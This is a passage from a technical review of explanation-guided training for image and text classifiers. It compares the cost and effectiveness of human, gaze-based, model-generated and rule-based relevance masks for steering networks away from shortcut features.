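The correlation of 0.82 between box size and energy score arises partly because larger boxes score higher even when a network spreads its attribution evenly over the whole image. Such a network would score 0.60 if the box covered 60% of the image, but only 0.05 if it covered 5%. When Sauter and colleagues divided the score by the square root of the number of pixels in the box, the correlation fell to 0.17.

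They then tried a similar correction in the loss:

$$
\mathrm{Energy^*} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EPG}}{\sqrt{\text{box area}}}
$$

On VOC, this correction gave a higher F1 but a lower energy score than the original energy loss. It may simply have weakened the guidance. If the area is in pixels, the correction divides the energy score by 100 for a 100-by-100-pixel box, and Sauter and colleagues gave both losses the same weight. The correction only changes how much each image counts, with small boxes counting more. The best attribution map for a given image stays the same because the box area is fixed. A fair test of whether counting small boxes more helps would require retuning the loss weight.

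The energy score also counts background inside the box as correct. Sauter and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the share of all positive attribution that falls on the object. On 100 COCO photographs, each with a single labelled class, a guided B-cos network averaged 0.35 on the energy score and 0.16 on the stricter measure. On average, about a third of the attribution inside the box was on the object. The loose fit of boxes may explain part of the rest, but a good energy score doesn't guarantee that a network is using the object.

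### Where a box is likely to fail

A box is a poor choice when the shortcut lies on the object or right beside it. If a coloured patch touches a skin lesion, a box around the lesion probably includes part of the patch, and none of the four losses would discourage the network from using that part. An exact outline would exclude the patch, but it wouldn't help with a shortcut on the lesion itself.

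Boxes also fit thin objects poorly. A pole 100 pixels long and five pixels wide, lying at 45 degrees, fills only about 9% of its box. If an annotator draws one box around scattered objects, such as a flock of birds, most of the box is also background. Rao and colleagues avoided this by giving each object its own box and combining the boxes into one mask.

With an "ignore this" mask, the penalty acts inside the box, so if a loose box around the coloured patch overlaps the lesion, the penalty trains the network to ignore part of the lesion. An exact outline is therefore more likely to be worth the time for an "ignore this" mask than for a "use only this" mask.

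Boxes around objects can also leave out useful evidence. Sauter and colleagues asked survey respondents whether the car in each of six photographs was real or a toy. The surroundings often make this clear by showing how big the car is. Respondents named the car itself as the main basis for their decision only 24% of the time. A "use only this" box around the car would penalise a network for using clues in the surroundings. For a task like this, annotators should mark the evidence for the label, which may not be the object.

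### Marking evidence in fine or coarse detail

Researchers have tested this kind of marking on iris scanners, which people may try to fool with a printout, an artificial eye or a patterned contact lens. A classifier has to tell these fakes from live eyes, and the evidence isn't always in the iris. For a dead person's eye, for example, it may be in the corners of the image.

Crum, Webster and Czajka (2024), in *Grains of Saliency*, tested how precise the marks need to be. They started from existing annotations in which several people had marked the features that supported their decisions, and averaged these into a graded map. They also made a plain region containing every pixel that anyone had marked, and a box around that region. As a comparison, they used automatic segmentations of the iris. They then trained three types of convolutional network on 765 images, and ran a similar test on computer-generated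 faces. These are the average AUCs:

| Mask used in training | Iris attacks | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 54.9% |
| Box around the marks | 88.7% | 58.9% |
| Plain region | 91.0% | 59.8% |
| Graded map | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| Automatic segmentation | 88.5% | 52.6% |

On irises, the plain region did best, and the box was no better than no mask. Outlining the iris itself didn't help, which supports marking the evidence instead of the object. On faces, more detail gave better averages, but the standard deviations were about four to six points, so the order could be due to chance.

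The loss may have contributed as much as the boxes to the failure on irises. Crum and colleagues used CYBORG, which changes the loss but leaves the network intact (*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, 2024). It penalises the squared difference between the network's attribution map and the human one, so like L1 it rewards filling the box. The energy loss might have worked better with the same boxes, but they didn't try it.

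Crum and colleagues conclude that simpler marks could greatly reduce the cost of annotation. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the plain region combined marks from several people. One person's quick sketch would be much cheaper, but it might miss evidence that someone else would have marked.

### Scribbles and clicks

Marks simpler than a box save little more. In the price quotes that Zhang and colleagues collected, a box cost 8.5% as much as an exact outline, a scribble 6.1%, and a single point 5.6%.

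A scribble has the opposite problem to a box because it covers too little of the object. If only the scribble is marked as relevant, RRR\* and the energy loss discourage the network from using the rest of the object. PPCE suits scribbles better because it ignores everything outside the mark, but this also means it doesn't directly discourage background shortcuts. Scribbles are better suited to "ignore this" masks. With the 2017 penalty, an annotator can scribble over a shortcut without affecting unmarked pixels, although the network may still use parts of the shortcut that the scribble missed.

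### Recording where people look

An eye tracker can record where an annotator looks, with no need to draw anything. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly-supervised Medical Image Segmentation with Gaze Annotations*, compared gaze with other marks on images of polyps, which are growths in the gut. They asked an annotator to look over each polyp thoroughly, including its edges, and then trained a network to outline polyps. The table gives the estimated time to annotate 900 images and the best Dice score, a measure of overlap on which 100% is perfect:

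| Annotation | Hours | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outline | 18.7 | 82.1% |
| Points | 4.8 | 75.6% |
| Box | 3.1 | 73.3% |
| Scribble | 2.6 | 67.2% |
| Gaze | 2.2 | 77.8% |

Gaze was the quickest and gave the best results apart from exact outlines. However, each kind of mark used its own training method, and the task was to outline polyps, so the Dice scores are only indirect evidence about explanation supervision. The annotation times are more relevant. Gaze took about 9 seconds per image and a box about 12, a modest saving once the eye tracker and annotator training are counted.

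Other studies report larger savings, but under more favourable conditions. In *Supporting Mitosis Detection AI Training with Inter-Observer Eye-Gaze Consistencies* (2024), 14 people looked at each microscope image of dividing cells for an average of 2.6 seconds, compared with 10.3 seconds to annotate one by hand. The researchers caution that the two set-ups were too different for a fair comparison. In *GazeXPErT* (2026), annotating a tumour on a PET/CT scan took a median of 0.81 seconds. Software proposed a box around the bright area nearest the reader's gaze, and readers changed about 19% of the boxes they accepted. This works because many tumours are bright on PET scans, but most shortcuts would be harder to find automatically.

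Gaze may also contain information that deliberate marks leave out. Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, compared gaze, hand annotations and automatic segmentations on the iris task, using the same type of network and the same kind of loss for all three. They left one of seven types of attack out of training, tested the network on that type, and repeated this for each type with 12 training runs. They set the threshold so that the network wrongly rejected 1% of live eyes, and measured the share of attacks it missed:

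| Mask used in training | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Automatic segmentation | 78.9% |
| Hand annotations, three versions | 78.9–80.3% |
| Gaze, four versions | 67.1–69.5% |

Only gaze improved on training without masks. The best version used people's first impressions of each image, with stray glances removed. It cut the share of printouts missed from 55.4% to 19.2%. For printouts showing patterned contact lenses, the share missed rose from 23.4% to 39.4%, but this change was not statistically significant. Results varied so much between types of attack that the 95% confidence interval for the best version's average ran from about 42% to 93%.

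The advantage of gaze doesn't seem to come from its maps being more diffuse. Dowling and colleagues blurred one version of the hand annotations until they were as spread out as the gaze maps, and these still didn't help. They suggest that the instructions may explain this, because annotators had to mark five regions. Some may have added unimportant features to reach five, and others may have needed more. The gaze data also came from a separate study with different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the eye tracker.

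Gaze hasn't always improved accuracy. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2023) used gaze recorded while radiologists dictated their reports. The recordings came from *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, which covers 2,616 X-rays read by five radiologists.

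Radiologists look over almost the whole X-ray, so a map of everything they looked at wouldn't show which area belonged to which diagnosis. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues matched gaze to speech. For each abnormality a radiologist mentioned in a sentence, they kept the places the radiologist looked at from up to 1.5 seconds before the sentence began until the last mention of the abnormality in that sentence.

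One network trained with gaze maps on 1,724 X-rays, and another trained with ellipses that radiologists had drawn on the same images. Both networks also trained on about 187,500 X-rays that had only labels. Gaze improved the network's maps of where abnormalities were, but not its diagnoses. The average AUC over ten labels was 76.5% with gaze, 76.5% with ellipses and 76.7% with neither.

The test X-rays came from the same hospital as the training images, so any shortcuts the model learned probably still worked on them. The experiment therefore can't show whether gaze would help where shortcuts fail. But if hospitals recorded gaze during routine work, radiologists would spend almost no extra time on these masks.

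## Masks made by other models instead of people

On photographs with one prominent object, masks made by another model have worked as well as outlines drawn by people. A computer can make 1,500 masks in about eight minutes, while a person would need about 33 hours. But many of these models find objects, and the object isn't always the evidence for the label, so someone still has to decide what the classifier should use.

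### Splitting a photograph into object and background

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, describe a method called TokenCut that finds the main object in a photograph. It relies on a vision transformer trained with DINO, a method that needs neither labels nor masks. There are four steps:

1. The transformer divides the photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a list of features for each.
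2. A program compares every pair of patches. It gives the pair a link of 1 if their features are similar enough, and 0.00001 otherwise.
3. It divides the patches into two groups with as little linking between them as possible, relative to each group's total links.
4. It takes one group as the foreground and keeps the largest connected piece.

If C(A,B) is the sum of the links between groups A and B, and V is the set of all patches, the third step looks for the split with the lowest value of

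$$
\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}
$$

Checking every possible split would take too long, so the program solves an easier problem. Let E be the table of links, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each patch's total links. The program solves

$$
(D-E)\,y = \lambda D\,y
$$

and takes the solution with the second-smallest λ. This gives each patch a number, and the program splits the patches at the average.

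Suppose a photograph has 196 patches, 20 of a bird and 176 of water, and each patch links strongly only to others of the same kind. Separating the bird from the water gives a value of about 0.00009, which is clearly better than the value of about 1 from cutting the water in half.

The program still has to work out which group is the object. Wang and colleagues assume that the foreground has fewer links to the rest of the image, so they choose the group containing the patch whose number is furthest from zero. In this example, the bird's numbers are about 77 times as large as the water's. But if the bird filled 150 of the 196 patches, the water would have the larger numbers, and the program would choose it instead. Real backgrounds are less uniform, but a close-up can still break the assumption.

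TokenCut takes about 0.32 seconds per photograph on one graphics processor. Its box matched an object in 68.8% of VOC 2007 photographs and 58.8% of a set of COCO photographs, which are often more crowded.

### Choosing a region by point or by name

Segment Anything (SAM), a model Meta released in 2023, takes a point or a box as a prompt and outlines whatever is there, without naming it. A person could therefore get a detailed outline with one click. To mask a dataset without an annotator, a program has to supply the prompts, for example as a grid of points, and then choose which of the resulting outlines to treat as relevant.

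A vision-language model lets people choose the region in words. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to match images with captions. For Waterbirds, they wrote two prompts, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". They used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that works on a network's feature maps, to find which parts of each photograph raised CLIP's match score.

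This gives a 7-by-7 map for each prompt. They averaged the two maps, enlarged the result to the size of the photograph and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. Call this map A<sub>i</sub>. It marks relevant regions, so they used 1 − A<sub>i</sub> in a version of the gradient penalty:

$$
L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\mathrm{CE}_i + \lambda\left\|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\odot(1-A_i)\right\|_1\right]
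$$

m is the number of images in the batch, and CE<sub>i</sub> is the cross-entropy for image i. A pixel with a relevance of 0.3 gets 70% of the full penalty, so an uncertain map gives a weaker training signal instead of a wrong binary label.

On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was about 15 points higher than with the best alternative tested, a network with built-in attention. CLIP itself often did worse than an ordinary network at telling waterbirds from landbirds. A model can therefore supply useful masks for a task it performs badly, as long as it can find the right part of the image.

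The prompts can also change which task the network learns. Petryk and colleagues kept the same training photographs and labels but used prompts such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy at classifying the background rose from 72.9% to 80.2%.

The method also helped on photographs without a planted shortcut. Accuracy in classifying five kinds of red meat, with "meat" in the prompts, rose from 67.4% to 71.2%. When the network classified people in COCO photographs as women or men, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 74.2% for women but fell from 83.6% to 79.8% for men.

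### TokenCut masks against human outlines

None of those experiments compares automatic masks with human ones. Chefer and colleagues did so when they fine-tuned seven vision transformers on the same small set of ImageNet photographs, once with human outlines and once with TokenCut masks. These are the gains on ImageNet-A, in percentage points:

| Network | Human outlines | TokenCut masks |
|---|---|---|
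| ViT, medium | +8.1 | +7.0 |
| ViT, large | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| AugReg, small | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| AugReg, medium | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| AugReg, large | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| DeiT, small | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| DeiT, medium | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Average | +5.8 | +6.1 |

On ObjectNet, the average gain was 5.0 points with either kind of mask. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell less with the automatic masks, by 0.5 points compared with 0.8. The difference of 0.3 points on ImageNet-A is too small to show that TokenCut masks are better, since choosing a different random set of classes changed the medium ViT's accuracy by about as much. But the results are good evidence that human outlines had no important advantage here.

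Several features of the experiment favoured TokenCut. ImageNet photographs usually have one prominent object, and the label usually names it. The vision transformers divide images into 16-by-16-pixel patches, as TokenCut does, so much of the detail in a human outline is lost. Most of the benefit also came from discouraging use of the background, and a rough mask is often enough to identify most of the background.

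### Segment Anything against a trained masker

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about automatic masks. It compares SAM's masks with those from a small network, the masker, which is trained alongside the classifier in a method called ALIGN.

The masker produces a map M(x) with values from 0 to 1. Its main loss compares the probability of the correct class y when the classifier receives only the marked region with the probability when it receives only the rest:

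$$
L_{\text{dist}} = \left[f_y\big(x\odot M(x)\big) - f_y\big(x\odot(1-M(x))\big) - 1\right]^2
$$

The loss is lowest when the marked region is enough to identify the class and the rest of the image doesn't help. Two other terms keep the region small and smooth. The researchers train the classifier alone for 200 iterations, then alternate between updating the masker and updating the classifier, whose Grad-CAM map has to match the mask.

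They used VLCS, which combines about 25,000 photographs from four collections, and Terra Incognita, which has about 11,000 photographs in ten categories from four locations. In their first test, they blurred everything outside the mask and ran classifiers they had already trained on the blurred photographs. On VOC 2007, an ordinary ResNet-18 was 85.4% accurate on the original photographs, 80.0% with SAM's masks and 85.9% with the masker's. On LabelMe, the figures were 80.8%, 75.1% and 81.1%.

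SAM's masks must have hidden something the classifier was using, but that could have been a shortcut. The masker, by contrast, can mark shortcuts as useful, because marking any region that helps the current classifier identify the label lowers the masker's loss. If the classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds, those regions include the water.

The second test used the masks in training. These are the accuracies on VLCS, with a separate classifier for each collection:

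| Mask used in training | VOC 2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| SAM | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| ALIGN's masker | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Accuracy was lower with SAM masks than without masks on all four of these collections, although Hong and colleagues write that SAM masks improve it. SAM masks also did worse than using each pixel's brightness as the mask, even though brightness has little to do with where the object is. It's hard to attribute these differences to how well the masks locate objects. The masker itself raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points over training without masks, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs.

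Four volunteers also compared the masker's masks with SAM's. They judged the masker's better in 149 comparisons and worse in 115. SAM's masks were sometimes irrelevant, fragmented or almost empty.

### The formal argument for better masks

Hong and colleagues support their experiments by comparing three idealised models. The first uses everything in the image, the second uses all the evidence on the object and nothing from the background, and the third uses only some of the evidence on the object. They suggest that SAM's masks lead to a mixture of the first and third.

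When only the background changes, the output of f<sub>2</sub> changes less than that of a model that uses everything. Under the training conditions, the best possible f<sub>2</sub> also has an error no higher than the best possible f<sub>3</sub>. If x<sub>obj</sub> is all the evidence on the object and x<sub>sub</sub> is part of it, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{obj}})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x_{\text{sub}})\big]
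$$

In words, extra information can't increase the lowest achievable squared error.

To connect stable outputs with accuracy in new conditions, they state a bound on how much the mean squared error (MSE) can change between the training conditions S and new conditions T. If labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1 and the average squared label stays the same, the bound is

$$
\left|\mathrm{MSE}_T - \mathrm{MSE}_S\right| \;\le\; 4\left|\mathbb{E}_T[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_S[f(x)]\right|
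$$

This is false as stated. Suppose that the right answer is always 0 and the model predicts 0 for every training image. In the new conditions, a changed background makes it predict 1 half of the time and −1 the other half. The average prediction is 0 in both cases, so the bound allows no change, but the error rises from 0 to 1. A similar bound does hold for pairs of images that have the same object and label but different backgrounds:

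$$
\left|\mathrm{MSE}_T - \mathrm{MSE}_S\right| \;\le\; 4\,\mathbb{E}\left|f(x_T) - f(x_S)\right|
$$

The general idea therefore survives: a model whose predictions don't change with the background keeps its accuracy when the background changes.

The point about extra information also applies to the background, so under the training conditions the best model that uses everything does at least as well as f<sub>2</sub>. Even perfect masks could therefore slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary test photographs, which makes that accuracy a poor measure of mask quality.

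### Whether the two results conflict

Chefer and colleagues measured gains on photographs unlike the training data. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers with SAM masks but tested them only on photographs from the same collection as the training data. On such photographs, TokenCut masks also reduced accuracy slightly. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and SAM masks might still have helped on photographs whose backgrounds differ from those in the training data.

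Hong and colleagues did run such a test on ALIGN, with mixed results. They trained on one VLCS collection and tested on another, and ALIGN had the best accuracy of five methods in eight of 12 combinations. For example, it reached 96.6% when trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, compared with 90.0% for ordinary training. When they trained on one Terra Incognita location and tested on another, ALIGN had the best accuracy in only one of 12 combinations, and its average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary training. It did better on AUC, ranking first in six of the 12.

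The masks and losses differed too. TokenCut returns one region per photograph, chosen because it stands out. SAM can outline almost anything, and Hong and colleagues don't say which prompts they used or how they chose among its outlines. LabelMe and SUN09 contain many wide scenes where the labelled object may be small, so TokenCut might have struggled there as well.

Hong and colleagues' loss penalizes any mismatch between the attribution map and the mask, everywhere in the image, like the L1 loss, which oversized boxes harmed most. Chefer and colleagues weight the background term almost seven times as heavily as the foreground term, so background wrongly included in the mask does less harm. Neither team tried the other's segmenter, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from SAM.

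### When the shortcut is an object

All of these segmenters can help when the shortcut is in the background, such as water behind a bird. Shortcuts that are themselves objects are harder to handle. For example, a coloured patch beside a skin lesion may stand out more than the lesion, so TokenCut could select the patch. Training the network to use only the area inside that mask would teach it to rely on the shortcut.

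Naming the object helps if the vision-language model can find it. Petryk and colleagues show photographs of meat and birds where CLIP's map highlighted the wrong region and their classifier also failed to ignore the distractions. They also warn that CLIP may have learned biases of its own from web captions. Their prompts for Waterbirds mentioned only a bird; the class name "waterbird" might have drawn CLIP's map towards the water.

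No segmenter can separate a shortcut from the evidence when they occupy the same pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates people's ages but uses race as a shortcut. Outlining the person doesn't help, because age and race both affect how the face looks.

The object can be the wrong target even when there is no shortcut on it. Automatic outlines of the iris, for example, gave no benefit in the experiments on detecting fake eyes.

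### Masks learned from class labels

ALIGN's masker learns from class labels, so it doesn't need an object to be named. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) also learns masks from class labels, but does so inside the classifier. At several stages of a convolutional network, a small extra network selects which positions in the feature map to keep and sets the others to zero. The classifier must then predict from what remains.

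On datasets with misleading backgrounds, they also limit the area that the network can keep. Training starts with the whole image and gradually lowers the target to 25% or 35%. If r is the share kept and τ the target, the added loss is (r − τ)². These are results for ConvNeXt-tiny, a small modern convolutional network, with the ranges covering four versions of AIM:

| Dataset | Accuracy without AIM | Accuracy with AIM | Energy score without AIM | Energy score with AIM |
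|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-95, worst group | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% | 68.3% | 63.0–77.1% |
| Waterbirds-100, worst group | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% | 57.2% | 57.2–68.5% |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5% | 71.0–77.4% | 74.4% | 72.6–85.0% |

In Waterbirds-95, 5% of the training photographs contradict the shortcut. TravelingBirds has backgrounds that predict the bird species in training but not in testing.

The gain on Waterbirds-100 is much larger than the one Rao and colleagues achieved with boxes on 1% of the images, although the networks differed. It is also surprising, because the labels fit the background as well as they fit the bird. One version raised worst-group accuracy by 37.5 points without changing the energy score, so better localisation can't be the whole explanation.

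Alshami and colleagues suggest that a network that can keep only a limited area of the image keeps the features that generalise best. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because a small patch of water would also fit within the limit, as would most stickers and stamps. The grey swatch in Decoy MNIST covers only 2% of the image, so a network could keep all of it and discard most of the digit. A person also has to judge how large the evidence is to set the area limit, although the limit is only one number.

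### Combining radiologists' masks with an automatic rule

In a chest X-ray, the evidence is often a faint change in the lung, with no separate object to find. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, combined radiologist-verified boxes and outlines with a rule that needs no masks. The rule says that the attention maps for different conditions should differ. For C conditions with attention maps A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>C</sub>, the loss is their average similarity:

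$$
L_{\text{DAL}} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\frac{\langle A_i, A_j\rangle}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}\right|
$$

Each pair contributes 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers tested four conditions on 553 X-rays, after training on data from 3,025. They report AUC and two other measures, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depend on the network's yes-or-no decisions:

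| Guidance | AUC | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks only | 88.4% | 66.9% | 56.3% |
| Automatic rule only | 89.3% | 67.6% | 56.5% |
| Both | 89.3% | 69.4% | 58.3% |

The same kind of network without either form of guidance had an AUC of 88.1% and an MCC of 57.5%. Human masks added nothing to AUC once the rule was in place. They may have improved the final decisions, but F1 and MCC varied by about 1 to 2.5 points between runs, so the advantage is uncertain.

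Shu and colleagues also report in slides that the combined method found 69.7% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, compared with 63.8% for the unguided network. They don't give the false alarm rates, and a network can find more cases just by flagging more patients.

The rule can also be wrong when two conditions affect the same part of the lung, because their maps should then overlap. Even maps that don't overlap can highlight two different shortcuts. The experiment used official training and test sets from the same collection, so it can't show whether the rule removes shortcuts. It also didn't vary the number of human masks, so how much annotation the rule could save is unknown.

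### Automatic outlines that people correct

People can also check automatic masks instead of drawing their own. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this called DeepFuse. The user names the relevant kinds of object, such as "person". DeepFuse then uses Mask R-CNN, a network that detects and outlines 80 kinds of object, to flag images where the classifier relies on something else and to suggest a better region. The user accepts the suggestion or redraws it.

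Twelve people who had built image classifiers used DeepFuse to correct a network that classified people by gender. The researchers had stamped a green star in the corner of a third of the training photographs of men. Mask R-CNN can't recognise the star, but a mask that marks the person as relevant excludes everything else, including the star.

Participants spent an average of 25 minutes reviewing 500 photographs, or about three seconds per photograph. Their times ranged from 12 to 47 minutes. Outlining one person in each photograph by hand would take about 11 hours. Six of the 12 participants said that judging the right region was subjective.

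Average test accuracy was 47.6% before fine-tuning, 79.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 82.95% after fine-tuning with the corrected masks, so most of the improvement didn't require masks. The overlap between the network's attribution maps and the people rose from 0.12 to 0.26 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.39 with masks.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the shortcut disappeared. In both the validation and test photographs, all the women and none of the men had stars. If the fine-tuning used the validation photographs, as seems likely, a network could have learned that a star means a woman and scored well on the test. Test photographs with stars on equal numbers of men and women would have avoided this. Sun and colleagues do provide useful evidence on annotation time, since checking a suggested outline was clearly much faster than drawing one.

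### Extending a few human masks to the remaining images

A model trained on masks drawn by people could learn to find evidence instead of objects. People would mask a small set of images, train a second model to predict those masks, and use its predictions as masks for the rest. Bellver and colleagues used this method to train networks that outline objects.

The second model could be a segmenter, or a classifier already trained with human masks. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, networks trained with the CYBORG loss had attribution maps that agreed better with human saliency maps and varied less between training runs. Such maps could serve as masks for unmarked images.

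Predicted masks are likely to be most useful where the evidence changes position from image to image, as on X-rays. When it stays in one place, the original masks can be copied. But the predictions also repeat the annotators' habits, so if the annotators always missed a particular sign of disease, the second model would probably miss it in every image too. Checking a random sample by hand would catch many of the model's own mistakes, but the same annotators might not notice the ones it learned from them.

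### Rationales from language models

A language model can do the same job for text. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 that trained small models on explanations written by large ones. Written explanations differ from masks because they may use words that don't appear in the text. To get a mask, a developer can instruct the language model to copy the phrases that support the label. A program then looks for each phrase in the text, marks its words as relevant if it finds them, and rejects the phrase if it doesn't.

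At the speed Joshi and colleagues measured, a person would need about 211 hours to mark rationales in all of the SST training reviews. A language model could save much of that time, and their loss could use its rationales without any change.

However, the phrases that a language model selects may be plausible but omit some of the evidence, and a "use only this" rationale penalises the classifier for using whatever was omitted. The language model could also label new reviews directly. With human annotators, new labels became more useful than rationales at larger budgets, and a language model makes both so cheap that the budget is effectively large. The relevant comparison is therefore between a small classifier trained on the language model's rationales and one trained on additional reviews labelled by the language model.

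## Masks generated by a rule or by one judgement about a feature

Segmenters and language models produce a new mask for each example. If a shortcut always takes the same form, a person can state once what is irrelevant, and a simple program can mark it in every image. Writing the rule takes as long for 100 images as for a million, and checking it takes hardly longer for the larger set because a person only needs to check a random sample. If someone checks n randomly chosen masks and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no mistakes in 300 masks would therefore put it below 1%. Checking that many would take 15 minutes at three seconds each, the time people took per photograph with DeepFuse.

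### Fixed positions

The simplest rule is a list of positions. The grey swatch in Decoy MNIST is always in one of the four corners, so a rule could mark all four in every image without locating the swatch. The mask would cover 64 of the 784 pixels, and the digits rarely reach those corners.

In a table, the rule is a list of columns. Ross and colleagues built a dataset called Iris-Cancer by joining two small, well-known datasets. Each of its 100 rows has four measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and each tumour type is always paired with the same iris species. Their network classified 92% of test rows correctly, averaged over 350 random splits of the data. When they removed the four iris columns from the test set, accuracy fell to 81%. When they trained with the mask A set to 1 in those columns for every row, the network was almost exactly as accurate without the iris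 measurements as with them.

Someone who knew about the problem could also have deleted the four columns. When a rule marks the same feature in every example, deletion is the obvious alternative to a penalty. It removes the shortcut completely, which a penalty may not. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because masks can be imprecise and because many features matter only in some examples. For instance, the corner of a photograph may usually be background but occasionally contain part of the object.

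### Finding coloured patches on skin

A shortcut that moves around needs a rule that can find it. In the skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear beside about half of the harmless lesions and none of the malignant ones. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, made masks for them as follows:

1. They divided each photograph into segments with SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels. A patch usually became a segment of its own because its colour differs from the rest of the image.
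2. They calculated each segment's average colour, both as red, green and blue values and as hue, saturation and brightness.
3. They kept the segments whose average was far from what they call the typical Caucasian skin tone.
4. Patches stand out in different ways, some by their saturation and others by their hue, so they applied the filter recursively.

The dataset has 19,372 photographs of harmless lesions, and about 9,700 of them contain patches. Drawing a box around one patch in each by hand would take about 19 hours at seven seconds per box. Rieger and colleagues released the masks, so Heo and colleagues could use them in their own experiments without repeating the work.

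Because the rule relies on a reference skin tone, it could mark ordinary darker skin as a patch, and on any skin it could miss a patch close to the reference colour. Dark lesions also differ from the skin around them, and if the thresholds don't separate them from patches, the penalty trains the network to ignore the lesions. Rieger and colleagues noticed that, after training, patches far from Caucasian skin tone seemed to receive less attribution than other patches. They suggest that the network finds such patches easier to identify, but the rule may also have missed more of the others. If most photographs show light skin, a random check of the masks could overlook errors on dark skin, so it would be better to sample each skin tone separately.

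### Word lists

In text, the rule can be a list of words. Rieger and colleagues planted three shortcuts in short film reviews and told the program which words to treat as irrelevant. Their training method, CDEP, splits the network's output into a part due to the chosen words and a remainder, then penalises the first part. These are the accuracies on reviews without the planted pattern:

| Words that gave away the label | No penalty | CDEP |
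|---|---|---|
| "text" or "video" | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "the" or "a" | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "he" or "she" | 64.2% | 78.0% |

The last row covers only test sentences that contain the pronouns, which appeared in about 2% of the training data. Two-word lists are an unusually easy case because the researchers planted the words and so knew the lists were complete.

Identity terms in toxicity and hate-speech classifiers are harder to mask by rule. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" are common in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to flag harmless comments that contain them. A person could list 50 such terms in an afternoon, and a program could mark them in any number of comments. But the list won't cover misspellings, new slang or indirect references, and a longer list will include more words with other meanings, such as "black" and "straight". The terms are also sometimes relevant, because whether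 a comment counts as hate speech can depend on whom it attacks. A strong penalty for relying on them could therefore make the classifier miss real abuse.

A program can also mark relevant words from a list. For example, it can use a sentiment lexicon to mark words such as "marvellous" and "dull" as the rationale in any review. *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021) calls such marks distantly labelled, and argues against pushing a model to focus entirely and equally on them. It adds two losses that let the model keep using important words the list omits, and reduce training on listed words that don't help. In the phrase "not at all funny", for example, a lexicon would probably mark "funny" and leave out "not", so a strict "use only this" loss would penalise the classifier for using "not".

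### One judgement for each learned feature

It is hard to write a rule that finds tree branches or fingers in a photograph, but a trained network may already have a unit that responds to them. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used such units to make masks. They started with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because units in the last layer of such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

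The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so they ranked them. If r̄<sub>j</sub>(i) is the average activation of unit j on training images that the network assigns to class i, and w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from that unit to the class score, the unit's importance is

$$
\mathrm{IV}_{ij} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}
$$

The study used the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. Five crowd workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the unit most, heatmaps of where it responded, and altered images that exaggerated the feature, then decided whether the feature was part of the main object, part of something else or in the background. By majority vote, they judged 1,000 features to be core, meaning part of the main object, and 160 to be spurious.

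For each pair, a program took the 65 images of the class that activated the unit most. It made each image's mask by rescaling the unit's activation at each position to run from 0 to 1 and enlarging the result to the size of the image. This produced masks for 52,521 images. To check them, workers compared the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked images for each spurious feature. In 152 of the 160 cases, most workers said the heatmaps showed the same thing.

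Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the judgements to all 1,000 classes. Workers earned 10 cents per task in the first study, or about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per answer. The table applies that rate to both datasets:

| | 232 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 52,521 | 1,281,167 |
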